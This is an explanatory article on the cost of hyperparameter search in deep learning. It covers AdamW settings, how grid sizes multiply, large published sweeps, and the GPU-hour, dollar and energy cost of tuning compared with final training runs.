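# The cost of hyperparameter search in deep learning, and how papers should report it

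## Hyperparameters, trials and what a search is for

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it, layer after layer, by large sets of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The training program feeds examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next examples, often many thousands of times. Hyperparameters are the settings that someone has to fix before training starts, such as the size of those shifts. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a person or a tuning service adjusts hyperparameters between training runs, while the model learns its weights during a run.

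Researchers find good hyperparameter values mostly by trying them out, a process called hyperparameter search, or tuning. The number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters being tuned, but does not grow with the number of weights. A network with a billion weights takes far longer to train on each attempt than one with a million, but both may have the same eight hyperparameters to tune and therefore the same number of combinations.

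### The optimizer and its settings

Many of the hyperparameters that matter most belong to the optimizer, the rule that computes the new weights at each training step. The simplest such rule, stochastic gradient descent, starts from the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. It then moves each weight the other way:

θ ← θ − η·g

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer that most language-model researchers use, has more parts. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, gives a simplified version of its step:

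θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·m / (√v + ε)

In this rule, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, so consistently large gradients don't produce proportionally large steps.

Seven settings come up again and again in the research on tuning:

- The learning rate (η) sets how far each step moves the weights; too low a value makes training slow, and too high a value keeps it from settling.
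- Weight decay (λ) shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which keeps weights from growing very large.
- Warmup is the number of opening steps over which the learning rate climbs to its full value, since AdamW's running averages are unreliable at first.
- The batch size is the number of training examples that go into each step.
- The momentum terms (β₁ and β₂ in AdamW) set how slowly the running averages m and v forget old gradients.
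- Gradient clipping puts a ceiling on the size of the gradient, so that one freak batch cannot throw the weights far off.
- Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's internal units at each training step, as a guard against memorising the training data.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eight hyperparameters for AdamW, counting its two momentum terms separately. These were everything on this list except dropout, plus ε. Other hyperparameters lie outside the optimizer, such as the number of layers, and the choice of optimizer can itself be a hyperparameter. Some exist only when another has a certain value. For example, plain stochastic gradient descent has no β₂.

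AdamW also matters here because it is the usual baseline, the existing method that researchers compare new ones against. Some frontier models, such as the Kimi K2 line, use a newer optimizer, Muon, but *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes AdamW as the standard for training language models.

### One trial from start to finish

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou et al., 2026) compares AdamW, which treats each weight in a matrix separately, with Muon, which updates the whole matrix at once. One of its test cases is a small language model with 33.6 million weights, and the search on that model is small enough to follow in full.

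They first divided their text into non-overlapping parts. The network learned from 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They held out another 5 million tokens as a validation set, for choosing between configurations, and 5 million more as a test set, used only to score the final choice.

A configuration is one value for every tuned hyperparameter. The search space is the list of those hyperparameters and the values each may take. A grid is every combination of values drawn from a short list for each hyperparameter. One of the AdamW configurations had a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and a β₂ of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues did not tune warmup, which always took the first 5% of the steps, or the clipping ceiling, which stayed at 1.0.

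The program then trained the network for 1,000 steps, with 16 passages of text in each. A number called the seed fixes everything random about the training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. A run is one training of one network, with one configuration and one seed. A trial is the evaluation of one configuration. Each trial here took a single run, but a researcher can average out luck by giving every configuration several runs with different seeds, which multiplies the compute per trial by the number of runs.

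After the run, the configuration needs a score. Akhtar and colleagues used the average validation loss over the whole of training, which rewards a configuration for learning quickly as well as for reaching a low final loss. Wen and colleagues used only the final loss. The two rules can select different configurations from the same set of runs, so the scoring rule is part of the search.

Then the researcher picks another configuration and repeats the process. Akhtar and colleagues ran 23 trials for each optimizer: twelve at first, six more to extend the edges of the search space, and a last five at low and high learning rates and with strong weight decay. Extending the edges is useful because, if the best value found lies close to the boundary, a better one may lie just beyond it. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, makes this a routine check.

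Akhtar and colleagues chose the configuration with the best validation score and trained it again with five new seeds, this time for the full 5,000 steps. They fixed all their choices and analysis rules before looking at the test set, then scored each finished network on it once.

The winner's validation score is too flattering to report as the result, because every score contains some luck and the best of 23 scores is likely to have had more than its share. In some searches, luck also leads to a poor choice of configuration. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) uses "overtuning" for the case where a search tries a configuration that does better on test data, then drops it for one that only looks better on validation data. The paper reanalyses the records of seven large collections of tuning experiments. Leaving aside searches with almost nothing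 to gain, about 60% showed no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the one they started from.

Overtuning was mainly a problem with small datasets, and it was minimal in PD1, a deep-learning benchmark. When training a large network on plenty of data, the risk of picking a bad configuration because of overtuning therefore seems small. The overly favorable score is still a problem for anyone who plans to publish it.

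### Why each trial costs a training run

Feurer and Hutter (2019), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the problem formally. The search space is Λ = Λ₁ × Λ₂ × … × Λ_N, where Λₙ holds the allowed values of the nth hyperparameter, and a configuration λ is one point in that space. Write V(λ) for the validation loss to expect from a network after training with λ. The search looks for

λ* = argmin V(λ), over all λ in Λ

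which is to say, the configuration with the lowest expected validation loss. On paper this is an ordinary minimisation problem. What sets it apart is the price of a single value of V. To learn V(λ) at one point, the researcher has to train a network with λ and see how it does, and that training is a large minimisation problem of its own. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call this the nested nature of the problem. Their example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, which takes more than two hours to train on the small CIFAR-10 picture collection on one modest rented cloud machine. At that rate 23 trials, one after another, take nearly two days. And that is a small network by current standards.

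Training can set millions of weights in one run, while eight hyperparameters need dozens of runs, because training uses the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every weight at once, so each step has a direction. For hyperparameters there is usually no such slope to follow, although some methods compute one under extra assumptions. There is also no usable formula for V. Franceschi and colleagues describe it as a function that may have several separate low points, long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and that gives a slightly different answer when a trial is repeated with a new seed.

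Wen and colleagues published a sequence of AdamW trials on a small language model. Lengthening the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered the validation loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size from 256 to 128 then lowered it to 3.263, and doubling the clipping threshold after that made no difference to three decimal places. So the model was somewhat sensitive to warmup and batch size near these values, and barely sensitive to clipping. It's hard to see how anyone could have worked that out without running the trials.

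Past experience is of limited help in choosing hyperparameters because the best values vary between networks. The best learning rate generally depends on the network's architecture, and the best weight decay typically depends on its size. Hyperparameters also interact, meaning that the best value of one changes with the value of another. A researcher who tunes the learning rate and then changes the batch size may have to tune the learning rate again.

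### Two reasons to search

People run these searches for two purposes. The first is to get one good model. An engineer with a product to ship, for example, can stop as soon as the score is good enough. Franceschi and colleagues note that most tuning in practice aims to find reasonably good configurations quickly rather than the true optimum. If the search misses a better configuration, the model performs only a little worse than it could have.

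The second purpose is to compare two methods, for instance a new optimizer and AdamW. This asks for more, and a little algebra shows why. Let a be the lowest loss that method A can reach anywhere in its search space, and b the lowest that method B can reach. No real search gets all the way there, so suppose the searches fall short by s_A and s_B. The experiment then measures

(a + s_A) − (b + s_B) = (a − b) + (s_A − s_B)

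The researcher wants to know a − b, but the measured difference also includes the difference between the two shortfalls, and the result alone can't separate them. If a new optimizer's best loss were 3.280 on the model in the AdamW example above, it would beat AdamW's starting configuration (3.298) but lose to AdamW after two changes (3.263). An engineer can accept a shortfall of 0.035, but here it is enough to reverse the finding, which is how uneven tuning produces unfair comparisons.

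For the second purpose, Google's tuning guide usefully sorts hyperparameters into three kinds. The scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are the ones the researcher must retune for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, and each one limits the conclusion. In an experiment on whether more layers help, the number of layers is scientific, and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because a deeper network may need a different one. The researcher can fix the type of activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, if earlier experiments found that depth does not affect which type is best, or if a conclusion about that one type is enough.

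Tuning one optimizer and reusing its settings for another saves money but works badly, because the same setting can have a very different effect in each. On their 33.6-million-weight model, Akhtar and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 0.01 for Muon and 0.0003 for AdamW, a factor of about 33. This ratio also varies between studies. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that in its experiments, which trained existing language models further, Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's. Part of the disagreement may come from how each implementation scales Muon's step, but each optimizer still needs its own search.

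Feurer and Hutter add that a comparison is fair only if all the methods receive the same level of tuning. The tuning budget, meaning the trials or computing time used to choose a method's configuration, is therefore part of the experiment. Akhtar and colleagues gave AdamW and Muon 23 trials each, then ran the two winning configurations in pairs that shared a seed. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs (four tasks, five seeds each), and on the 33.6-million-weight model its loss was 7.01% lower on average. A result this consistent is unlikely to come from luck in the final runs. It is harder to rule out luck in the choice of configurations, because all the trials used a single seed and another seed might have led to a different choice for either optimizer. The final runs don't test for this, since they all used the configurations already chosen, and Akhtar and colleagues say they did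 not measure it.

### Trials, runs and GPU-hours

There are three common units for the cost of a search. Trials count configurations. Runs count trainings, so 23 trials with five seeds each make 115 runs. GPU-hours count machine time, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor (the kind of chip that does most neural-network training) working for one hour. If every run is alike, the three fit together:

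GPU-hours = trials × runs per trial × GPUs per run × hours per run

A search can look much larger when measured in trials than in computing. For AdamW and Muon together, over four tasks, Akhtar and colleagues used 184 trials to choose configurations and 40 runs for the final comparison. But each trial was only a fifth of the full length, so the search was equivalent to about 37 full runs and took slightly less computing than the comparison. Shortening the trials is risky, because settings that look best after a fifth of the steps may not be best at the end. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training as the learning rate falls.

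The same number of trials can also take different amounts of time. With the basic implementation that Akhtar and colleagues used, Muon processed data at 34 to 47% of AdamW's speed, so the same 23 trials took two to three times as much GPU time with Muon.

GPU-hours reflect that difference, so they are also useful for comparing the methods themselves. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) found that Lion, a simpler optimizer than AdamW, needed the fewest GPU-hours for training, although AdamW gave the best results on later tasks. But chips differ in speed, so a figure in chip-hours means little unless the paper names the chip. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained on 128 of Google's TPU v5 lite chips, which they estimate do about as much work together as 12 Nvidia H100s.

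## How the number of configurations multiplies

A grid search runs one trial for every configuration in the grid, so writing down the values to try also settles the number of trials. Suppose the list has three learning rates and four batch sizes. Each learning rate has to meet each batch size, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 configurations. Adding two values of weight decay means running all twelve at the first value and again at the second, so 24. For d hyperparameters with m₁, m₂, …, m_d values,

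number of configurations = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_d

If every hyperparameter has the same number of values, k, the product is k^d.

The number of configurations is the product of the number of values for each hyperparameter. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that five hyperparameters with four values each make 1,024 configurations, not the 20 that adding would give. Even a modest search can produce thousands. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) gives a small network four options each for the number of layers, the units per layer, the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay, and three for the activation function. That makes 3,072 configurations, which would take one GPU 64 days at half an hour each.

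### A grid for AdamW

Now take the eight AdamW hyperparameters that Wen and colleagues tuned, with four values of each. The learning rates might be 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, the batch sizes 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, and so on down the list. Assume that one run takes one GPU-hour, which is short for a language model. The grid then grows like this:

| Hyperparameter added | Configurations so far | GPU time |
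|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 4 | 4 hours |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 hours |
| Weight decay | 64 | 2.7 days |
| Warmup | 256 | 11 days |
| β₁ | 1,024 | 43 days |
| β₂ | 4,096 | 171 days |
| Gradient clipping | 16,384 | 1.9 years |
| ε | 65,536 | 7.5 years |

The order of the rows is arbitrary, and whichever hyperparameter comes last adds 49,152 runs. Here it is ε, the small constant in AdamW's update step. Including ε in the grid multiplies the number of runs by as much as including the learning rate does. Researchers who are confident in ε's usual value can fix it there and reduce the search from 7.5 GPU-years to 1.9.

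With five values per hyperparameter, the grid has 390,625 configurations and takes about 45 GPU-years. Using more GPUs shortens the search but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. A thousand GPUs would finish the smaller grid in under three days but would still use 65,536 GPU-hours.

One of Wen and colleagues' AdamW sweeps has three or four values for each of the eight hyperparameters. Testing every combination would have taken 15,552 runs, but the sweep has 20 because it changes one hyperparameter at a time. It has one run for the starting configuration and one for each of the 19 alternative values, so the number of runs grows by addition instead of multiplication. However, such a sweep never tries two changes together, so it can miss a pair of values that work well only in combination.

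Inverting the formula shows that N trials, spread evenly over a full grid of d hyperparameters, allow N^(1/d) values of each. Scheidegger calculates that 60 trials over six hyperparameters allow about two values each. With eight hyperparameters, even two values each take 256 trials. Testing two values can give a researcher some idea of whether higher is better than lower, but not of where the best value lies.

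### Finer grids and repeated grids

Four values per hyperparameter is coarse, and the best learning rate may well fall between two of them. Doubling the number of values changes k^d into

(2k)^d = 2^d × k^d

so the grid grows by a factor of 2^d, which for eight hyperparameters is 256. Going from four values to eight turns 65,536 runs into 16,777,216, or roughly 1,900 GPU-years. Someone who keeps the old end points and only fills in the midpoints gets off more lightly, with seven values instead of eight, but 7⁸ is still 88 times the original grid.

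Everything else in an experiment multiplies the total just once, by its own count:

total runs = configurations × seeds × datasets × model sizes × methods

Running two methods on four datasets with five seeds each multiplies the number of runs by 40. Doubling the resolution of a grid over eight hyperparameters multiplies it by 256, because the number of hyperparameters, d, is an exponent in the size of the grid. The number of seeds is only a factor, so a sixth seed adds 20% to the number of runs, while a ninth hyperparameter with four values quadruples it.

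These factors multiply the number of runs in the grid. In one sensitivity study, a grid of 625 settings grew to over 4.3 million runs. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers and tuned each one separately in six combinations of model size and amount of data, which makes 66 searches. If each search had been a full grid of 15,552 runs, the total would have passed a million. GPU-hours would have grown even more than the number of runs, because larger models take longer per run.

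Multiplying by the number of methods gives the exact total only when all the methods have grids of the same size. Suppose a new optimizer has the same eight hyperparameters as AdamW plus one more. At four values each, its grid has 262,144 configurations and AdamW's has 65,536. Comparing the two takes five times as many runs as tuning AdamW alone, but multiplying by the number of methods would give only twice as many.

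Cross-validation multiplies the number of trainings further. Researchers with small datasets, in medicine for instance, often use it because a single validation set of a few dozen patients gives an unreliable score. They split the data into several parts, train once for each part with that part held out, and average the scores. In the nested version, each of ten parts serves in turn as the test set, and researchers choose the configuration by five-fold cross-validation on the remaining data. Each configuration then needs 50 trainings, so the 1,024 configurations that Baygin and colleagues count need 51,200, plus ten more to retrain the chosen configuration once for each test set.

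### Hyperparameters that exist only some of the time

All of this assumes that every configuration includes every hyperparameter, but often some are conditional. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), which describes a system for choosing a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters together, gives the standard definition of a conditional hyperparameter as one that is active only when another, called its parent, takes certain values. For example, β₂ is conditional on the choice of optimizer.

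In a conditional search space, each value of the parent hyperparameter defines a branch. The number of configurations in a branch is the product of the numbers of allowed values for the other hyperparameters, and the total is the sum over all branches. An inactive hyperparameter contributes a factor of one. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) builds this into its notation by giving each inactive hyperparameter a placeholder as its only allowed value.

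A search might cover both AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, again with four values for each hyperparameter. The two optimizers share five hyperparameters: learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size and clipping. SGD also has a momentum coefficient, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 configurations. AdamW also has β₁, β₂ and ε, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536. The total is 69,632. A program that crossed both optimizers with all nine hyperparameters would list 2 × 4⁹ = 524,288 configurations, most of them duplicates that differ only in hyperparameters the chosen optimizer doesn't use.

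Handling the conditions properly avoids a lot of waste, but the number of configurations still grows exponentially. Another common parent hyperparameter is the number of layers. *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that each added layer brings at least one new hyperparameter, its number of units. With four possible widths per layer and up to four layers, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 networks, about three quarters of which have four layers. A fifth layer would add 1,024 more. *Hyperparameter Search in Machine Learning* (2015) puts the usual number of hyperparameters at five or fewer, but says it can reach the hundreds for complex algorithms or when the search also covers data preprocessing.

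### Melis, Dyer and Blunsom's count

It is easy to mistake k^d for d^k. A well-known example comes from 2017, before transformers replaced recurrent networks as the leading language models. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design, the LSTM, dated from 1997, and papers had reported better scores for newer designs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the newer designs would still score better if every design were carefully tuned.

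"On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models" compared the LSTM with the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, an architecture found by automated search. For each model, the researchers tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, three kinds of dropout, and the share of the weights used for input word embeddings. They also tuned a fourth kind of dropout for LSTMs with several layers. Google's tuning service, Vizier, chose each new configuration based on earlier results. Even with so few hyperparameters, the paper reports, the tuner needed thousands of trials before it stopped improving.

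The older design, the LSTM, did best. The models were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and with 24 million weights each, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the Recurrent Highway Network 62.2. The best published figures for the two newer designs had been 62.4 and 65.4, while an LSTM of the same size had scored 78.4 in 2014. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, the LSTM led by more, with 65.9 against 69.8 and 75.6. On a third, with training cut short, the three designs scored nearly the same.

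Tuning accounts for only part of the LSTM's improvement since 2014. The retuned models also had newer forms of dropout and used one table of word embeddings for both input and output, without which the LSTM was about five points worse. But all three designs had these advantages, so the ranking is fairly convincing. The LSTM's lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank was 1.4 points, only a little above the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues estimated to be a reliable difference in their set-up.

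They then asked whether a plain grid search could have replaced the tuner, which had taken about 1,500 trials for the four-layer LSTM. They examined a region around the best configuration covering 15 to 25% of each hyperparameter's range, and found that the vast majority of settings there came within 3.0 of the best perplexity. A grid with one value in every fifth of each range should therefore put at least one configuration in that region. They had dropped the hyperparameter for the input table, which left six to tune, with five values each. They gave the size of this grid as "6^5, nearly 8000" trials.

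The calculation swaps the base and the exponent. Six hyperparameters with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations, while 6⁵ = 7,776 is the count for five hyperparameters with six values each. The error doesn't affect the LSTM results, and correcting it strengthens the case against the grid, which needs about ten times the tuner's 1,500 trials rather than five. The error would matter more in a bigger search. For eight hyperparameters with five values each, the swapped formula gives 32,768 configurations, but the correct count is 390,625, about twelve times as many.

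The grid is also too coarse to separate designs whose perplexities differ by 1.4, because it only gets within 3.0 of the best perplexity. Halving the spacing would help, but the grid would then need a million (10⁶) trials.

### Grids that researchers have run in full

Some researchers do run every configuration when the models take little enough compute to train. Dick and Lonsway (2026) did this with ExaTune, a program that takes a list of values for each hyperparameter and sends every combination to a computing cluster as a separate job. They ran 285,080 configurations across eight pairs of a model and a dataset. Five-fold cross-validation of each configuration brought the total to over 1.4 million training runs. The models were older, smaller methods, such as random forests (which average many decision trees) and ridge regression, and none was a neural network.

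The biggest grid had 112,320 configurations. The model was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the task was to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Its size comes straight from the product rule:

12 × 13 × 30 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 112,320

The first three numbers are how many values the grid has for the number of trees, the maximum tree depth and the learning rate. Those three hyperparameters alone would give 4,680 configurations. The other three have two, two and six values, which multiplies the number of configurations by 24.

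Evaluating every configuration in a grid reveals its best score, which is normally unknown, so the results of an ordinary search can be compared with it. Dick and Lonsway ran four standard search methods on seven of the eight grids, with 100 trials each. One was random search, which draws configurations at random, and the other three were more elaborate. A hundred trials cover only 0.09% to 2.1% of these grids, but on average the searches came within 0.0011 to 0.0022 of the best score, with random search the furthest off. For most of the datasets the score was F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the Titanic data, random search reached 0.8778, the other three reached 0.8816, and the best of all 112,320 configurations scored 0.8831.

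A thousandth of the grid can get that close mostly because good configurations are common. On the Titanic grid, 12.7% of all configurations score in the top twentieth of the range of scores, so a hundred random draws will hit about a dozen of them. The hardest case was a dataset on diabetes in pregnancy, where fewer than one configuration in a thousand scored that well. All four searches still came within 0.0020 of the best score there, so the few best configurations were only slightly better than others that were easier to find.

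The gaps may be even less meaningful than they look. The Titanic dataset has 1,309 passengers, and if F1 were the share of correct predictions, random search's shortfall of 0.0053 would be about seven people. The highest of 112,320 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, as is the best validation score in any search. The configuration that earned it is the best for these particular splits of the data, but on new passengers it might do no better than those the searches found. Dick and Lonsway are interested in how performance varies across the whole grid, for example where it suddenly collapses, and a search that concentrates on the good regions leaves most of that unmeasured. They don't recommend full grids for choosing a configuration.

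A full grid can also contain fewer distinct models than configurations. One of the eight grids, with 32,040 configurations, is for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar old ones. The grid combines three ways of measuring distance with three values of an exponent, p, that only the Minkowski distance uses. For the other two distances, p is an inactive hyperparameter, so each distinct model appears at least three times. At least 14,240 of the 32,040 configurations are repeats.

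Full grids are rare for neural networks, and the networks involved are tiny. *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) includes a grid of 8,640 configurations for a small network, with training capped at 50 passes and using only a fifth of the data. The most thorough example is Klein and Hutter's *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), which varied nine settings of a network with two hidden layers. Each setting had between two and six values, giving 62,208 configurations. Klein and Hutter trained every configuration with four seeds on four datasets, for a total of 995,328 runs, so that others could test search methods by looking up results instead of training networks. This was feasible because the datasets had at most 32,100 training examples each and the networks trained on ordinary processors, without GPUs.

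Even this grid may have missed the best configuration, because the best values it found were at its edges. On all four datasets, the best configuration had the lowest learning rate tried, 0.0005, and the most units tried in the second layer, 512. Testing one lower learning rate with every combination of the other values would have added 10,368 configurations, or 165,888 runs.

Dick and Lonsway put the practical limit for full grids at about six hyperparameters and call the approach suited to classical machine learning rather than deep learning. (Eight hyperparameters with five values each give 390,625 configurations, not the more than a million they state. Passing a million takes a sixth value for each or a ninth hyperparameter.) Feasibility also depends on how long each trial takes. XGBoost had six hyperparameters on the Titanic data, and the cluster, running many jobs in parallel, finished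 that grid in 56 hours, or one configuration every 1.8 seconds. At one GPU-hour per configuration, the same grid would take nearly 13 GPU-years. If each of Klein and Hutter's million runs had taken two hours, about what ResNet-50 needs on CIFAR-10, together they would have used some 227 years of machine time.

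## Searches of tens of thousands of runs, and what they cost

Large searches usually cover only part of their grids, unlike Klein and Hutter's. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) sampled configurations at random to learn what distinguishes networks that do well on new images. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) sampled settings for agents, networks that learn by trial and error, here to move a simulated body. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of training image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar kinds of images. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) swept the learning rate on language models of many sizes. The parameterizations in its title are rules for how the starting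 weights and learning rates should change as a network gets wider.

| Search | What varied | Method | Runs | Scale of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Hutter | Nine settings of a small network | Full grid | 995,328 | At most 32,100 training examples, no GPU |
| Novak and colleagues | Optimizer and its settings, activation function, starting weights, width, depth | Random sample, weighted towards small networks | 335,671 | Usually 524,288 steps on small images |
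| Andrychowicz and colleagues | More than 50 choices, in eight groups | Random sample within each group | Over 250,000 | 1 or 2 million simulated time steps |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Hyperparameters of nine algorithms | Many random searches of 20 trials | 45,900 | Mostly a 50-layer image network |
| Everett and colleagues | Mainly the learning rate, for three optimizers and four parameterizations | Many small sweeps | Tens of thousands | 50,000 steps, up to 26.8 billion weights |

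### What the counts are made of

Novak and colleagues list every value they allowed, and multiplying the number of options gives the size of their full grid. They allowed five activation functions, four scales for the starting weights, 17 widths and seven depths. Four of the five optimizers had three learning rates and two batch sizes each, and the fifth used neither setting, which makes 25 optimizer settings and 59,500 configurations in total. Two datasets, true or random labels, and eight seeds multiply this by 32, to 1,904,000 runs. They trained 335,671 of these, or about 18%.

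To save computing, Novak and colleagues sampled small networks more often than large ones, and the few networks with the maximum width of 65,536 all had the minimum depth. This matters because they found that, among 2,160 networks that fitted all their CIFAR-10 training images, one with the most weights did best on new images. They believe the uneven sampling did no harm, based on smaller experiments in which they ran every configuration. But the full grid they describe stopped at a width of 3,000, so it can't show what happens in the widest networks.

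When Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled all the choices at once, the agents learned little or nothing, because one bad value can ruin a run and each added choice raises the chance of drawing at least one. So they varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest at settings known to work. They varied the learning rate in every group because it was likely to interact with the other choices. This design would not detect other interactions between groups.

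For the group on loss functions, they drew 2,000 configurations for each of five simulated bodies and trained each configuration with three seeds, which made 30,000 runs. The group on network architecture had 4,000 configurations per body, which made 60,000 runs. Together, the two groups account for about a third of all the runs.

The 30,000 runs on loss functions are more than a full grid would have needed. The six loss functions, with their own hyperparameters, come in 51 variants. Five learning rates and three settings for the number of passes over the data bring this to 765 configurations, or 11,475 runs. Because the program picked a loss function first, each loss function got about 333 of the 2,000 draws. The simplest has only 15 configurations, so each configuration was drawn about 22 times, while the one with the most hyperparameters has 480, about half of which the draws would have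 missed. The sample did give every loss function a similar number of trials, which suits the comparison the researchers wanted to make.

The 45,900 networks of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz come from a modest search repeated many times. Each of their datasets contains several domains, which are different sources or styles of picture. The experiment hides one domain during training and tests the network on it. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they ran just 20 random trials. They ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, so that their error bars would include luck in the search itself. Nine algorithms, 20 trials and three repetitions multiply to 540, and dividing 45,900 by 540 gives 85 trainings for each pass through the seven datasets. A dataset with four domains needs four trainings with one domain hidden, plus six with a pair of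 domains hidden, which one of the rules for choosing a configuration requires.

Ordinary training, which pools the domains and ignores where each picture came from, scored 85.7% on the PACS dataset, while the best earlier result was 84.5%. It also beat the published results on three other datasets. Tuning doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network than most earlier work and randomly altered the training pictures. But the specialised algorithms in their experiments had the same advantages, and ordinary training was still competitive with them.

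Everett and colleagues give only a rough total, but it came from many sweeps, none of them large. Three optimizers, four parameterizations and 14 model sizes make 168 combinations. Trying more than a dozen learning rates for each takes at least 2,184 runs. The team repeated these sweeps with different rules for setting the learning rate in each layer, and ran more experiments on ε. Neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of only 1.19 or 1.41.

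### From runs to money and energy

One run can cost thousands of times as much as another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computing into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. For ordinary training, they assume 15 to 35% utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour on an Nvidia H800, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second.

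The models in the Everett study all trained on the same amount of text, about 6.55 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. On these assumptions, the smallest model, with 9.9 million weights, needs 19 to 44 GPU-minutes and costs between 50 cents and just over two dollars. The largest needs about 850 to 2,000 GPU-hours and costs $1,300 to $5,900, about 2,700 times as much.

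If each run took one GPU-hour, training the 45,900 networks of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would cost $69,000 to $138,000, and training the 335,671 networks of Novak and colleagues would cost $0.5 million to $1 million. These figures are only illustrative, and small networks can cost much less. But training Everett and colleagues' largest model 45,900 times would cost at least $58 million, which is why the searches with the most runs use small networks.

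The best recent measurements of energy use come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power its GPUs drew during the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and used 1.95 million kilowatt-hours, or about 1.3 kWh per GPU-hour, including the servers and cooling. At that rate, 45,900 one-hour runs would use about 60,000 kWh.

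### Development compute and the final run

Published figures for training compute often cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum gave an early estimate of the omitted computing in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Training one of their own language-analysis models took 120 GPU-hours, but the project that produced it took 239,942, about 2,000 times as much. The project ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches.

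No one could afford that ratio with a large language model, where a single final run may take a million GPU-hours. For the previous generation of the Allen Institute's models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) put the final pretraining of the two models at about 391,000 kWh and called this a lower bound on the cost of development. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) then added the earlier experiments, including hyperparameter tuning, and found that they cost about as much as the final runs. For Olmo 3 the share was much higher. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2% of its GPU-hours to development, so the total was 5.6 times the cost of the final runs:

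| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

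Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each with its own hyperparameters and data to choose. The earlier estimate covered little beyond pretraining, where the final run is large compared with the experiments before it.

The 82.2% includes failed runs, tests of different data mixtures, and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), as well as hyperparameter search. The second row alone is 35% of all development, and Morrison and colleagues attribute its high share to experiments with data. Hyperparameter search must be well below 82.2% of the total, but the published breakdown doesn't give its exact share.

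Some of the search is counted with the final runs. The developers of the 32-billion-weight model put it through one fine-tuning stage twice, at learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.00008, and merged the two results, so both runs count as final. Together they took 18,070 GPU-hours, or $27,000 to $54,000 at Denain and Wu's prices.

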